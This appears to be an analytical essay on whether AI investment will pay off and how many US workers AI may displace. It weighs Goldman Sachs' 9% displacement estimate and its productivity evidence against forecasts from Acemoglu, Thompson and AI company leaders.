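Goldman thinks the investment will pay off, but its own results are closer to Slok's than that view would suggest. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in March the bank found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30% in two specific uses. Both can be true because any one task is usually a small part of a company's work. If customer support makes up 5% of a company's work and AI raises output there by 30%, the company produces only 1.5% more.

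Most large companies have not yet quantified their gains from AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 11% of S&P 500 companies quantified a productivity gain from a particular use, such as coding or customer support, and 2% quantified an effect on earnings. Both shares were unchanged from the first quarter. Goldman found no statistically significant difference in earnings growth between the companies that reported productivity gains and their peers. But 11% of the index is only about 55 companies, so a modest difference could have gone undetected.

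Workers report somewhat more progress. By June they estimated that AI had raised their productivity by a cumulative 2.2%, up from 1.6% a year earlier, according to figures that 龙 took from a Goldman note. An extra 0.6 points in a year would add substantially to national productivity growth. However, people judge their own output poorly, and an hour that AI saves adds nothing to production if the worker spends it on longer breaks.

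Executives seem to have a similar bias. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at typical US firms and found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The executives reported productivity gains and expected larger ones, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. Fortune covered another survey of thousands of executives, most of whom had seen no effect on productivity or employment.

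These studies suggest that AI is producing real gains in a few kinds of work, but so far the gains are too small and scattered to affect national figures. "Zero" is an exaggeration, but Slok is right that most of the promised payoff has not yet appeared.

### The $300 billion that the hyperscalers need

The companies building the data centres also depend on that promise, because their AI revenue comes mostly from what their customers spend. In September, Ryan Hammond's team at Goldman estimated that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta need about $300 billion a year in AI revenue to break even on their investment. According to UDN, the estimate covers the next five years.

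Breaking even in this sense might not be enough to recover the companies' investment. Revenue of $300 billion a year adds up to $1.5 trillion over five years, but the five companies are on course to invest about $2 trillion in 2026 and 2027 alone. Some of the equipment they buy will do ordinary computing or keep earning after five years, which could make up the difference. But the revenue also has to cover electricity and staff.

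Hammond's team said that AI revenue is growing fast but still falls short, though the press accounts give no figure. *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, from the economics newsletter econjared, argues that AI is a financial bubble. It estimates that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX have invested about $1.2 trillion in AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. It calculates that they need $520–850 billion of revenue next year, which it puts at three to four-and-a-half times this year's. That implies roughly $180 billion for 2026, or about 60% of Goldman's break-even figure.

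The gap could close fairly soon. Cloud revenue at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Oracle grew 48% in the second quarter, according to newmoney. If AI revenue grew that fast from $180 billion, it would reach about $266 billion in 2027 and $394 billion in 2028.

Earning a decent return is much harder than breaking even. In another report, Goldman estimated how much extra revenue the same six companies would need for a 15% return on what they invest in 2026 and 2027, according to JRJ's *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026). The table compares the estimates, with Goldman's $1.42 trillion taken as the total for three years.

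| Estimate | Test | AI revenue needed | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman, in newmoney | Break even, five companies | $300 billion a year | $300 billion |
| econjared | Break even on investment since 2024, six companies | $2.4 trillion over six years | $400 billion |
| Goldman, in JRJ | 15% return on 2026–27 investment, six companies | $1.42 trillion extra in 2028–2030 | about $470 billion |
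| econjared | Match the return on their existing businesses | $3.8 trillion over six years | about $630 billion |

These are the hyperscalers' revenues, and the end users of AI tools would have to spend more than that. If an accountant pays $100 for an AI tool, the toolmaker might pay $40 of it to a cloud provider for computing. Hammond's team therefore estimated that users would have to spend about $1 trillion a year on AI applications for the hyperscalers to earn good returns and the toolmakers to keep strong margins. That is two-thirds of what the world will spend on software in 2026.

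Today's revenue may also be less secure than it looks. Some of it comes from AI companies that the hyperscalers partly own, and scarcity keeps the price of computing power well above what Goldman assumes for the long run. But Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have $1.7 trillion of signed cloud contracts still to fulfil, which means much of the demand is already under contract.

Falling prices are a particular danger for the companies that build AI. They usually charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. In a June post, Apollo (2026) argued that if tokens became almost free for most uses, there would not be enough revenue for all the hyperscalers, even if demand for computing surged. But an insurer or a law firm needs cheap tokens to profit from AI. So AI could raise productivity throughout the economy and still be a bad investment for the companies that built it.

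It is also hard to predict which users will profit. Fortune (2026) gives the example of New York's taxis. Google Maps briefly helped make a taxi medallion, the licence to run a cab, one of the most valuable assets in the city, but within a few years Uber had upended the taxi business.

### Hatzius's answer

Jan Hatzius says AI investment will "ultimately" raise productivity and profits throughout the economy, but he doesn't claim that it has done so yet. Goldman's long-run forecasts assume a 15% rise in productivity. Flat margins in 2026, when Slok is writing, don't refute Goldman's view, because Hatzius is forecasting later gains.

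They disagree about how likely the payoff is. Slok doubts that cheap intelligence will do much for ordinary companies, because in business "intelligence is mostly judgment". He lists trust, unwritten rules and accountability among the things AI doesn't understand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big Tech is cashing in on AI*. This is a reason to expect a smaller payoff, but not zero, since companies also employ millions of people to do work that needs little judgment. Academic economists are divided as well. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes Daron Acemoglu's 2024 view that it is "difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains", and Erik Brynjolfsson's that AI has the potential for massive ones.

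Hatzius expects part of the payoff to come through labour market disruption. If an insurer can process claims with AI for less than it pays clerks, its profits rise or its customers pay less. The whole economy is better off once the clerks are doing other work. Until then they earn and spend less, which is why Hatzius expects the short-term effects to be negative.

### Whether AI can cut hiring without paying off

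The two economists' findings are hard to reconcile. A company that uses AI to do the same work with fewer people should have higher revenue per worker and, at least for a while, a higher margin. If companies outside tech have gained nothing from AI, it is harder to see how AI has reduced their need for staff.

A hypothetical company shows which explanations would fit. It has 100 employees who cost $100,000 each, sales of $20 million and a profit of $2 million. Five employees then leave, and the company does not replace them.

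| What happens next | Profit margin | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 10% | $200,000 |
| AI does their work for $100,000 a year | 12% | about $210,500 |
| AI does their work for $100,000, and customers get the savings | 10.2% | about $206,300 |
| The $500,000 goes on AI that doesn't help yet, and colleagues cover the work | 10% | about $210,500 |
| The company expected AI to help, but it doesn't, and output and other costs fall by 5% | 10% | $200,000 |

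Moving money from staff to AI leaves margins flat, because the company spends what it saves. This is probably common, since Open Magazine reports that around two-thirds of businesses fund AI from existing budgets, including those for software and labour. But moving the money would still raise revenue per worker if sales held up. Only the last case, in which the company cuts hiring too early and produces less, leaves both of Slok's measures flat.

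Some evidence also suggests that AI is doing useful work in the industries where hiring is weak. Goldman finds weaker employment growth in industries that use more AI, and the Kansas City Fed finds faster productivity growth in them. We would expect both if AI were replacing workers, but they don't prove that it is. Output per hour tends to rise whenever an industry loses staff faster than it loses sales, whatever the reason, and the heaviest users of AI include tech companies that Slok already counts among the winners.

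A simpler explanation for the difference between the two economists is that the effect on jobs is too small to show up in company accounts. Elsie Peng's April estimate of 16,000 jobs a month comes to about 0.12% of US payrolls in a year. If the invented company cut 0.12% of its staff instead of 5% and kept the same sales, its revenue per worker would rise from $200,000 to only about $200,240. Slok's figures are therefore almost no evidence against Goldman's estimate of the jobs lost to AI so far.

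The same calculation is less favorable to Hatzius. If each of those 192,000 jobs cost an employer $100,000 a year, AI would be saving employers about $19 billion a year, or 3% of the $581 billion that Goldman expects companies to invest in AI in the US in 2026. The savings would recur, and another year at the same pace would double them, but they would still be small compared with the investment. Companies could earn the rest by using AI to win customers and develop new products, the source of most of the gains in Baslandze's survey. If they don't, the investment can pay off only if AI displaces far more workers than Goldman has detected so far.

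## How many workers AI could displace, and when

In the note of 22 October, Joseph Briggs estimated that AI could displace up to 9% of US workers, or about 15 million people, over roughly ten years. Many of them would soon find other work, so this is not a forecast that 15 million people will be unemployed at once.

### How Goldman gets to 9%

Goldman assumes that AI will eventually raise labour productivity by 15%, and estimates from the historical relationship between technology and job losses that this would displace up to 9% of workers. That is 0.6% of workers for each percentage point of productivity. This matches iProUP's *Goldman Sachs estima cuántos trabajadores serán reemplazados por la IA*, which reports that each point has raised job destruction by a cumulative 0.5 to 0.6 points over the following two years. At the lower rate, AI would displace 7.5% of workers, which is presumably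 why Briggs wrote "up to" 9%.

Suppose a company with 1,000 employees becomes 1% more productive, so it can produce the same amount with about 990. If it dismissed the other ten, the rate would be 1.0. A rate of 0.6 means that about six lose their jobs, and the company keeps the other four by giving them different work or selling more output.

The forecast depends heavily on the 15% productivity gain. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity by only about 0.55% over the next decade. At Goldman's rate, that would displace about 550,000 workers instead of 15 million. The comparison is a little unfair because total factor productivity leaves out gains from extra equipment, but even a gain three times as large would displace fewer than two million workers.

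Briggs also expects slower hiring to reduce employment by another 3%, as Lichtenberg reported. Most headlines left out this reduction of about 5 million jobs, but it is the part of the forecast that most resembles what is happening now. Spread over ten years, it comes to around 40,000 jobs a month, roughly three to four times Goldman's current estimates of how much AI is slowing hiring.

### What 15 million people over ten years would mean

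If displacement were spread evenly, 1.5 million people would lose their positions each year. Whether that seems like a lot depends on the comparison.

Briggs compares a year of displacement by AI with the 29 million US jobs that end in a typical year. It would be about 5% of that total. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026. A year of displacement by AI would therefore be slightly smaller than one month of ordinary layoffs.

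But much of this turnover is fairly harmless, such as a shop letting its Christmas staff go in January. A better benchmark is the 7.4 million people in the government's survey of displaced workers for 2023 through 2025, or about 2.5 million a year. Another 1.5 million would be a 60% increase.

Briggs argued in Goldman Sachs' July podcast that creating new jobs 5% faster would absorb everyone AI displaces. The arithmetic is correct, since 5% of the 30 million jobs created each year is 1.5 million. But the task is harder than 5% suggests. Employment normally grows by only about 1 million a year, so if AI destroyed another 1.5 million jobs a year and job creation stayed the same, employment would fall by about half a million a year.

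### Why unemployment would rise by less than a point

The effect on unemployment depends on how many people lose their jobs each year and how long they take to find new ones. If 1.5 million people were displaced each year and each searched for six months, about 750,000 people, or 0.45% of the labour force, would be out of work at any one time.

In August 2025, Goldman Sachs estimated that unemployment has historically risen by 0.3 percentage points for every point of technology-driven productivity growth, and that the effect disappears after two years. At that rate, a 15% productivity gain spread over ten years, or 1.5 points a year, would raise unemployment by 0.45 points. The bank's January 2026 forecast was slightly higher, at a peak increase of about 0.6 points, or 1 million people (Edwards, 2026, *'Humans could go the way of horses'*).

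Unemployment depends on how quickly people are displaced as well as on how many. The table shows what would happen if the same 15 million people lost their jobs in five years instead of ten.

| | Ten years | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Workers displaced each year | 1.5 million | 3 million |
| Workers displaced each month | 125,000 | 250,000 |
| Compared with the 29 million jobs that end each year | 5% | 10% |
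| Increase over the recent number of displaced workers | 60% | 120% |
| Rise in unemployment, by Goldman's 2025 rule | 0.45 points | 0.9 points |

The five-year figure in the last row is probably too low. It is calculated as if people would find work as easily as before, although twice as many would be competing for new jobs, often with similar skills.

Goldman's own tests show larger effects. According to AEI's *Don't Expect an AI Job Apocalypse* (2026), the bank estimated in January that unemployment would rise by about 1.2 percentage points if either adoption were faster than expected or AI displaced more workers than past technologies. If both happened, it would rise by about 2.4 points, or 4 million people. An increase that large would be similar to the one after the dotcom bust, and would probably reduce consumer spending and lead to further job losses.

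### Why the estimate rose from 6–7% to 9%

Goldman's forecast is higher than in August 2025, when it expected AI to displace 6–7% of workers, because it raised the rate of displacement from between 0.4 and 0.5 to 0.6. It assumed a 15% productivity gain both times, so the higher number doesn't show that Goldman has become more worried about AI's abilities.

Infobae attributes most of the difference to a new method. It says the old estimate measured how many people would be unemployed at a given time, while the new one measures how many jobs end over the whole period. The old estimate can't literally have measured unemployment, because Goldman expected unemployment to rise by only half a percentage point while 6–7% of workers were displaced. Goldman probably based the old estimate on how unemployment had responded to past technologies, which would miss people who found another job quickly or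 left the labour force. The new method includes both groups.

The change is also small compared with the uncertainty. In 2025 Goldman gave a range of 3% to 14%, or 5 million to 24 million people, under different assumptions.

### Why layoffs may wait for a recession

Briggs's October note finds, from three kinds of evidence, that companies have tended to automate jobs when the economy slows.

- **Routine jobs.** The share of Americans working as clerks, secretaries, machine operators and in similar jobs stayed stable while the economy grew. It fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.
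- **Industries.** When technology raised an industry's productivity, unemployment rose by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more if the national unemployment rate was already increasing.
- **Disrupted occupations.** Briggs studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies had hit hard, including film projectionists, proofreaders and file clerks. Employment in them fell by an average of 25% in five years, and by an extra 4% for every point that national unemployment rose.

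For example, an occupation with 100,000 workers would have about 75,000 left after five years. If a recession raised unemployment by three percentage points during that time, about 63,000 would be left. Briggs chose these occupations because they were extreme, so the 25% decline is closer to an upper limit than a forecast for AI-exposed jobs in general.

Part of the explanation is that a manager who replaces the accounts department with software while orders are growing risks disrupting a profitable business. In a recession there is less business to disrupt, and the company may have to cut staff anyway. When demand returns, it can use the software instead of rehiring. David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei made a similar argument in October 2025, citing the recovery after the dotcom bust, when output grew well before employment did.

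The chart of routine jobs is suggestive but doesn't prove that automation caused the declines. Factories and offices cut staff in most recessions with or without new technology, and some of the work moved abroad. Four recessions are a small sample, and a pandemic caused one. The industry comparison is more useful because it measures how the effect of a productivity gain changes with the state of the economy, although a difference of 0.1 to 0.2 points is modest.

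If the pattern holds, slower growth in 2027 would matter mainly if it raised unemployment. A fading boost from AI investment might not raise it, especially while the labour force is hardly growing. But a fall in share prices or a sharp cut in investment could cause a recession, which would give companies a reason to automate sooner than they had planned.

Suppose employers brought forward three years of displacement during a recession, so that 4.5 million people lost their jobs in a single year. If half of them were still looking for work at the end of that year, AI would have raised the unemployment rate by about 1.3 percentage points, on top of any increase from the recession itself. Those people would also spend less, which would deepen the recession. Briggs therefore warned that AI could amplify the business cycle.

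The effects of a recession that started with an AI crash would be harder to predict. Companies would be under pressure to save money, and computing power might be cheap, but executives might trust AI less. Earlier recessions don't clearly show which influence would be stronger.

### The layoff wave that hasn't arrived

In its outlook published on 15 November, Goldman forecasts that the US economy will grow by 2.4% in 2027, with no recession. The bank expects hiring and layoffs to both stay low for another year and AI to displace more workers after that, so it regards the layoff wave many people feared in early 2026 as delayed.

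Layoffs have indeed stayed low. They came to only 1% of payrolls in September, though hiring was weak too, at 3.4%.

Sceptics have a simpler explanation, that AI may not cause mass job losses at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology". Narayanan expects people to spend more time checking and supervising as AI takes over the core of their work. He compares AI to a crane, since builders no longer carry steel beams themselves but still have jobs. The political writer Richard Hanania argues that managers also keep employees for reasons that have little to do with output. He says they like having people to boss around, want someone to share the blame if things go wrong, and don't want to feel bad about firing anyone.

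Hanania's argument helps explain why companies haven't laid off more people, but it is weaker evidence about what will happen later. A manager who keeps ten unnecessary employees while profits are high may not be able to keep them when profits fall. Briggs describes very similar behaviour. Both Goldman and the sceptics would therefore expect few layoffs in a year when the economy is growing.

The next recession would be a better test. If employment in AI-exposed occupations fell no more than in other office jobs, or recovered just as quickly, Goldman's theory would be hard to defend. As long as the economy grows, the bank could keep moving back the date when it expects a wave of displacement, but its outlook does predict a larger effect in the years after 2027.

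### Acemoglu expects small losses first and perhaps large ones later

Acemoglu told Goldman in the July podcast that he expects net job losses of "less than two to four percent" within five years. He thinks routine office tasks are the most vulnerable, such as those in customer service and back-office work, which employ 8 or 9 million Americans. A net loss of 2–4% would be 3.2–6.4 million jobs. If the losses were confined to those office jobs, even the lower figure would require AI to eliminate more than a third of them, which is a good reason to treat the range as a ceiling.

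Acemoglu, often counted among the AI sceptics, may be more pessimistic than Goldman about job losses. His figure is for net losses, after counting new jobs, whereas nearly everyone in Goldman's 9% eventually finds other work. This is compatible with his low forecast for productivity, because a machine that does a job only slightly more cheaply than a person displaces that person while adding very little to output.

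Acemoglu (2026), in *Will AI Replace Workers?*, argues that AI will displace workers slowly at first because impressive models still have to be turned into useful products. His example is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a program that could transcribe speech with 95% accuracy in 1997. Consumers gained little from the technology for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems. He expects AI to be able to replace less than 5% of work completely within ten years, and thinks most employers need reliable, ready-made applications before they can use it on a large scale.

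Beyond five years, Acemoglu's forecast depends on whether companies build AI to replace workers or to help them. In a school, for example, software could teach children without a teacher or help a teacher see which pupils are about to fall behind. He thinks AI that helps workers could be at least as productive, but that the industry invests too little in it because big technology companies are fixated on automation and underestimate human skills. If that continues, he expects larger net job losses over 10 to 15 years.

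Acemoglu gave a much more dramatic warning on *60 Minutes*, which CBS News transcribed on 4 October in *Artificial intelligence and the future of work*. He said US unemployment could triple over the next decade, according to NDTV's *Unemployment May Triple In US*. That would raise the rate from the current 4% to 12% and add about 13 million unemployed people.

This was his worst case, which assumes that companies and governments do nothing. It doesn't contradict the 2–4% estimate, which covered only the next five years. But his reasons have changed somewhat. In the July essay he wrote that AI's effects would appear slowly. In October he said that a transformation comparable to the first 80 years of the Industrial Revolution was taking place "in one or two years", which is hard to reconcile with AI replacing less than 5% of work in ten years.

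He also rejected the idea that people could simply move into jobs training AI. The company Mercor has assembled more than 100,000 freelancers for such work, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Triple Unemployment In Next Decade, Warns Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu*. That is less than 1% of the 15 million people Goldman expects AI to displace.

### Thompson thinks it matters which tasks AI takes over

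Neil Thompson, who studies technology at MIT, agrees that AI is improving very quickly but expects employers to adopt it much more slowly. An AI system can only do a job if it has the necessary information, which can be difficult to get. An automated receptionist at a doctor's surgery might book appointments easily, but it would need access to private medical records to answer many of the patients' questions. The system also has to be cheap enough to be worth using. Large companies can spread the cost over many transactions, so Thompson expects them to automate long before small ones.

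He also doubts that automating 30% of a job reduces demand for people in that job by 30%. The effect on demand depends on whether AI takes over the expert or the routine part of the job.

Satellite navigation automated the expert part of taxi driving, knowing the city in detail, so many more people could do the job. Wages fell, but the number of drivers, including Uber drivers, grew. Spell-checkers, by contrast, automated the easy part of proofreading and left the harder task of improving an argument. Fewer people could do that, and they were paid more.

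This is a serious problem for forecasts that turn exposure scores directly into job losses. If AI can do half the tasks in two occupations, employment could still rise in one and fall in the other. Large overall losses remain possible, because some jobs could disappear almost entirely. Thompson said it was too early to know whether new work would make up for those losses.

More reassuringly, Thompson's research finds that AI's abilities mostly improve gradually rather than in sudden jumps, so a bookkeeper can see the technology getting better and start preparing. That warning helps less if AI improves quickly, as Thompson acknowledged, or if employers wait for a recession and make several years of changes at once.

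### The leaders of AI companies

The largest forecasts of job losses have come from people who build AI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He argued that AI was broader than earlier technologies and advancing faster. It had gone from matching a smart high school student to nearly matching a smart college student in about two years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. He expected AI to help junior staff at first and then replace them.

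Amodei has since sounded more optimistic, but he hasn't withdrawn the warning. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone can do the remaining 10%. The next month he wrote that large, lasting job losses were still quite possible and might be inherent in a technology that copies so much of human thinking, according to ifeng's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026). He proposed wage insurance and tax breaks for companies that keep their staff. If demand for human labour fell permanently, he would support a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

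OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has retreated further. In May 2026 he said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how soon AI would affect entry-level office jobs, according to The Post Millennial's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that useless people could be pacified*. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that he didn't see a significant effect from AI on the US labour market, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both companies had been preparing to go public, which may have given their leaders a reason to sound less alarming. But warnings about mass job losses also advertise how powerful a product is, so commercial interest could bias these statements in either direction.

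Some people in the industry expect far worse. Tao Lin, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave his personal view in November that almost everyone would probably become permanently unemployable, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns*. He expects AI to match or exceed top human experts in nearly every field by around the end of 2027, and the job losses to take longer. He thinks people who lose their jobs would move into new ones for a while, until AI could do those too.

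### What mass unemployment would require

Anthropic's economists have done more than its leaders to show which assumptions lead to such results. In September, the company's research institute published three scenarios for the US economy to 2030. The figures below come from Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* and The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026).

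| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment among white-collar workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The modest scenario leaves unemployment among these workers at its normal 2.9%. Goldman's forecast lies between the modest and substantial scenarios. If the 15% gain Goldman predicts arrived evenly over ten years, output would be roughly 5% higher by 2030.

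In the extreme scenario, unemployment across the economy reaches 11.9%, according to NDTV Profit's *Claude-Parent's Stark Warning*. That is close to Acemoglu's worst case and only just within the range Amodei predicted. To reach that figure, the economists had to assume that AI affects about half of white-collar tasks, automates 90% of the affected work and creates no new white-collar tasks for people. They thought this would probably require self-improving AI and very rapid adoption.

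They also stressed that these are scenarios rather than forecasts, though some of the coverage obscured this. The National reported that more than one in five white-collar workers could be unemployed, but the paper's unemployment figure is 17.9%. White-collar employment falls by 21.5%, and some of the displaced workers find jobs in other occupations, where wages are a third higher than they would be without AI.

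In the substantial scenario, AI can do about half of knowledge work, most of it without help. Yet unemployment among white-collar workers rises by only 1.6 percentage points, partly because companies are slow to adopt AI. So the pace of adoption and the creation of new work can matter as much as what AI can do.

### Whether new work will appear

Goldman is confident that new jobs will appear because they have in the past. About 60% of American workers have occupations that didn't exist in 1940, and technology accounts for more than 85% of employment growth since then. More than 6 million people work in computer-related occupations that didn't exist 30 or 40 years ago, according to Edwards. Few people could have predicted most of those jobs, so new work may appear even if nobody can name it yet.

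Acemoglu replies that no economic law requires new jobs to match the ones lost. New jobs more than made up for lost ones in the 1950s and 1960s, but since about 1980 the economy has created too few good jobs for people without a degree. Many men in that group stopped working, and wages stagnated. This doesn't show up in an average over 80 years. He thinks that if the same happened to office workers now, it would be enough to produce the limited losses he expects.

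Both arguments assume that people remain better than machines at something employers will pay for. Goldman states this condition explicitly, doubting that higher unemployment will be permanent "as long as human labor maintains a competitive advantage" in some kinds of work. AEI points out that the bank is forecasting the effects of AI that automates particular tasks inside companies, not AI that can do everything a person can. Goldman and Lin therefore disagree more about what kind of AI will exist than about economics. If Lin is right about the technology, the history of computers and cars is a poor guide, because AI could also do the new jobs.

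### What AI agents can do at the end of 2026

Acemoglu's view of AI's abilities now looks too cautious for some kinds of work. He wrote in July that AI's achievements in areas like coding were mostly limited to laboratory conditions. By December, AI agents were often completing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Acemoglu had already told Goldman that coding might be an exception, because it is partly routine and programmers know how to check the results.

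Other office work is harder to hand over because agents still make mistakes. Thompson compares AI with a spreadsheet, which does far fewer things but never gets a multiplication wrong. If an insurer's agent needs 20 steps to settle a claim and gets each step right 99% of the time, it will settle only about 82% of claims without an error. At 95%, it will settle about 36%. The insurer then has to pay people to find the mistakes, which is roughly what Narayanan predicts. But because errors compound over many steps, small improvements in reliability can suddenly make a job worth automating, so progress may not stay slow.

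Physical work is a stronger limit on displacement. Acemoglu estimates that it makes up about half of all work in the US economy, and he calls the combination of AI and robotics the biggest unknown. Until robots can do much more of that work cheaply, AI could eliminate a large share of office jobs and still leave most Americans employed, though some people who lose office jobs may have to move into very different work, such as care.

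For work done on a computer, low adoption now seems to limit displacement more than AI's abilities do. Only a quarter of US establishments use AI, and the typical business spends very little on it. This supports Thompson, since AI has improved greatly while its measured effect on employment has stayed small. Displacement could therefore speed up without another breakthrough if companies made better use of the systems they can already buy.

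Goldman's 9% is a reasonable estimate for a technology that follows the historical pattern, but it is more likely to be too low than too high. The bank still assumes the 15% productivity gain it used in August 2025, although AI agents can do far more now than they could then. Its ten-year timetable could also prove too slow, because a recession could compress much of the displacement into a year or two. Unemployment of 10% or more by 2030 is still much less likely. For AI to cause it, companies would have to automate a large part of their office work in the next four years, after taking the last four to make modest changes to their hiring, and create almost no new work for the people they replaced.
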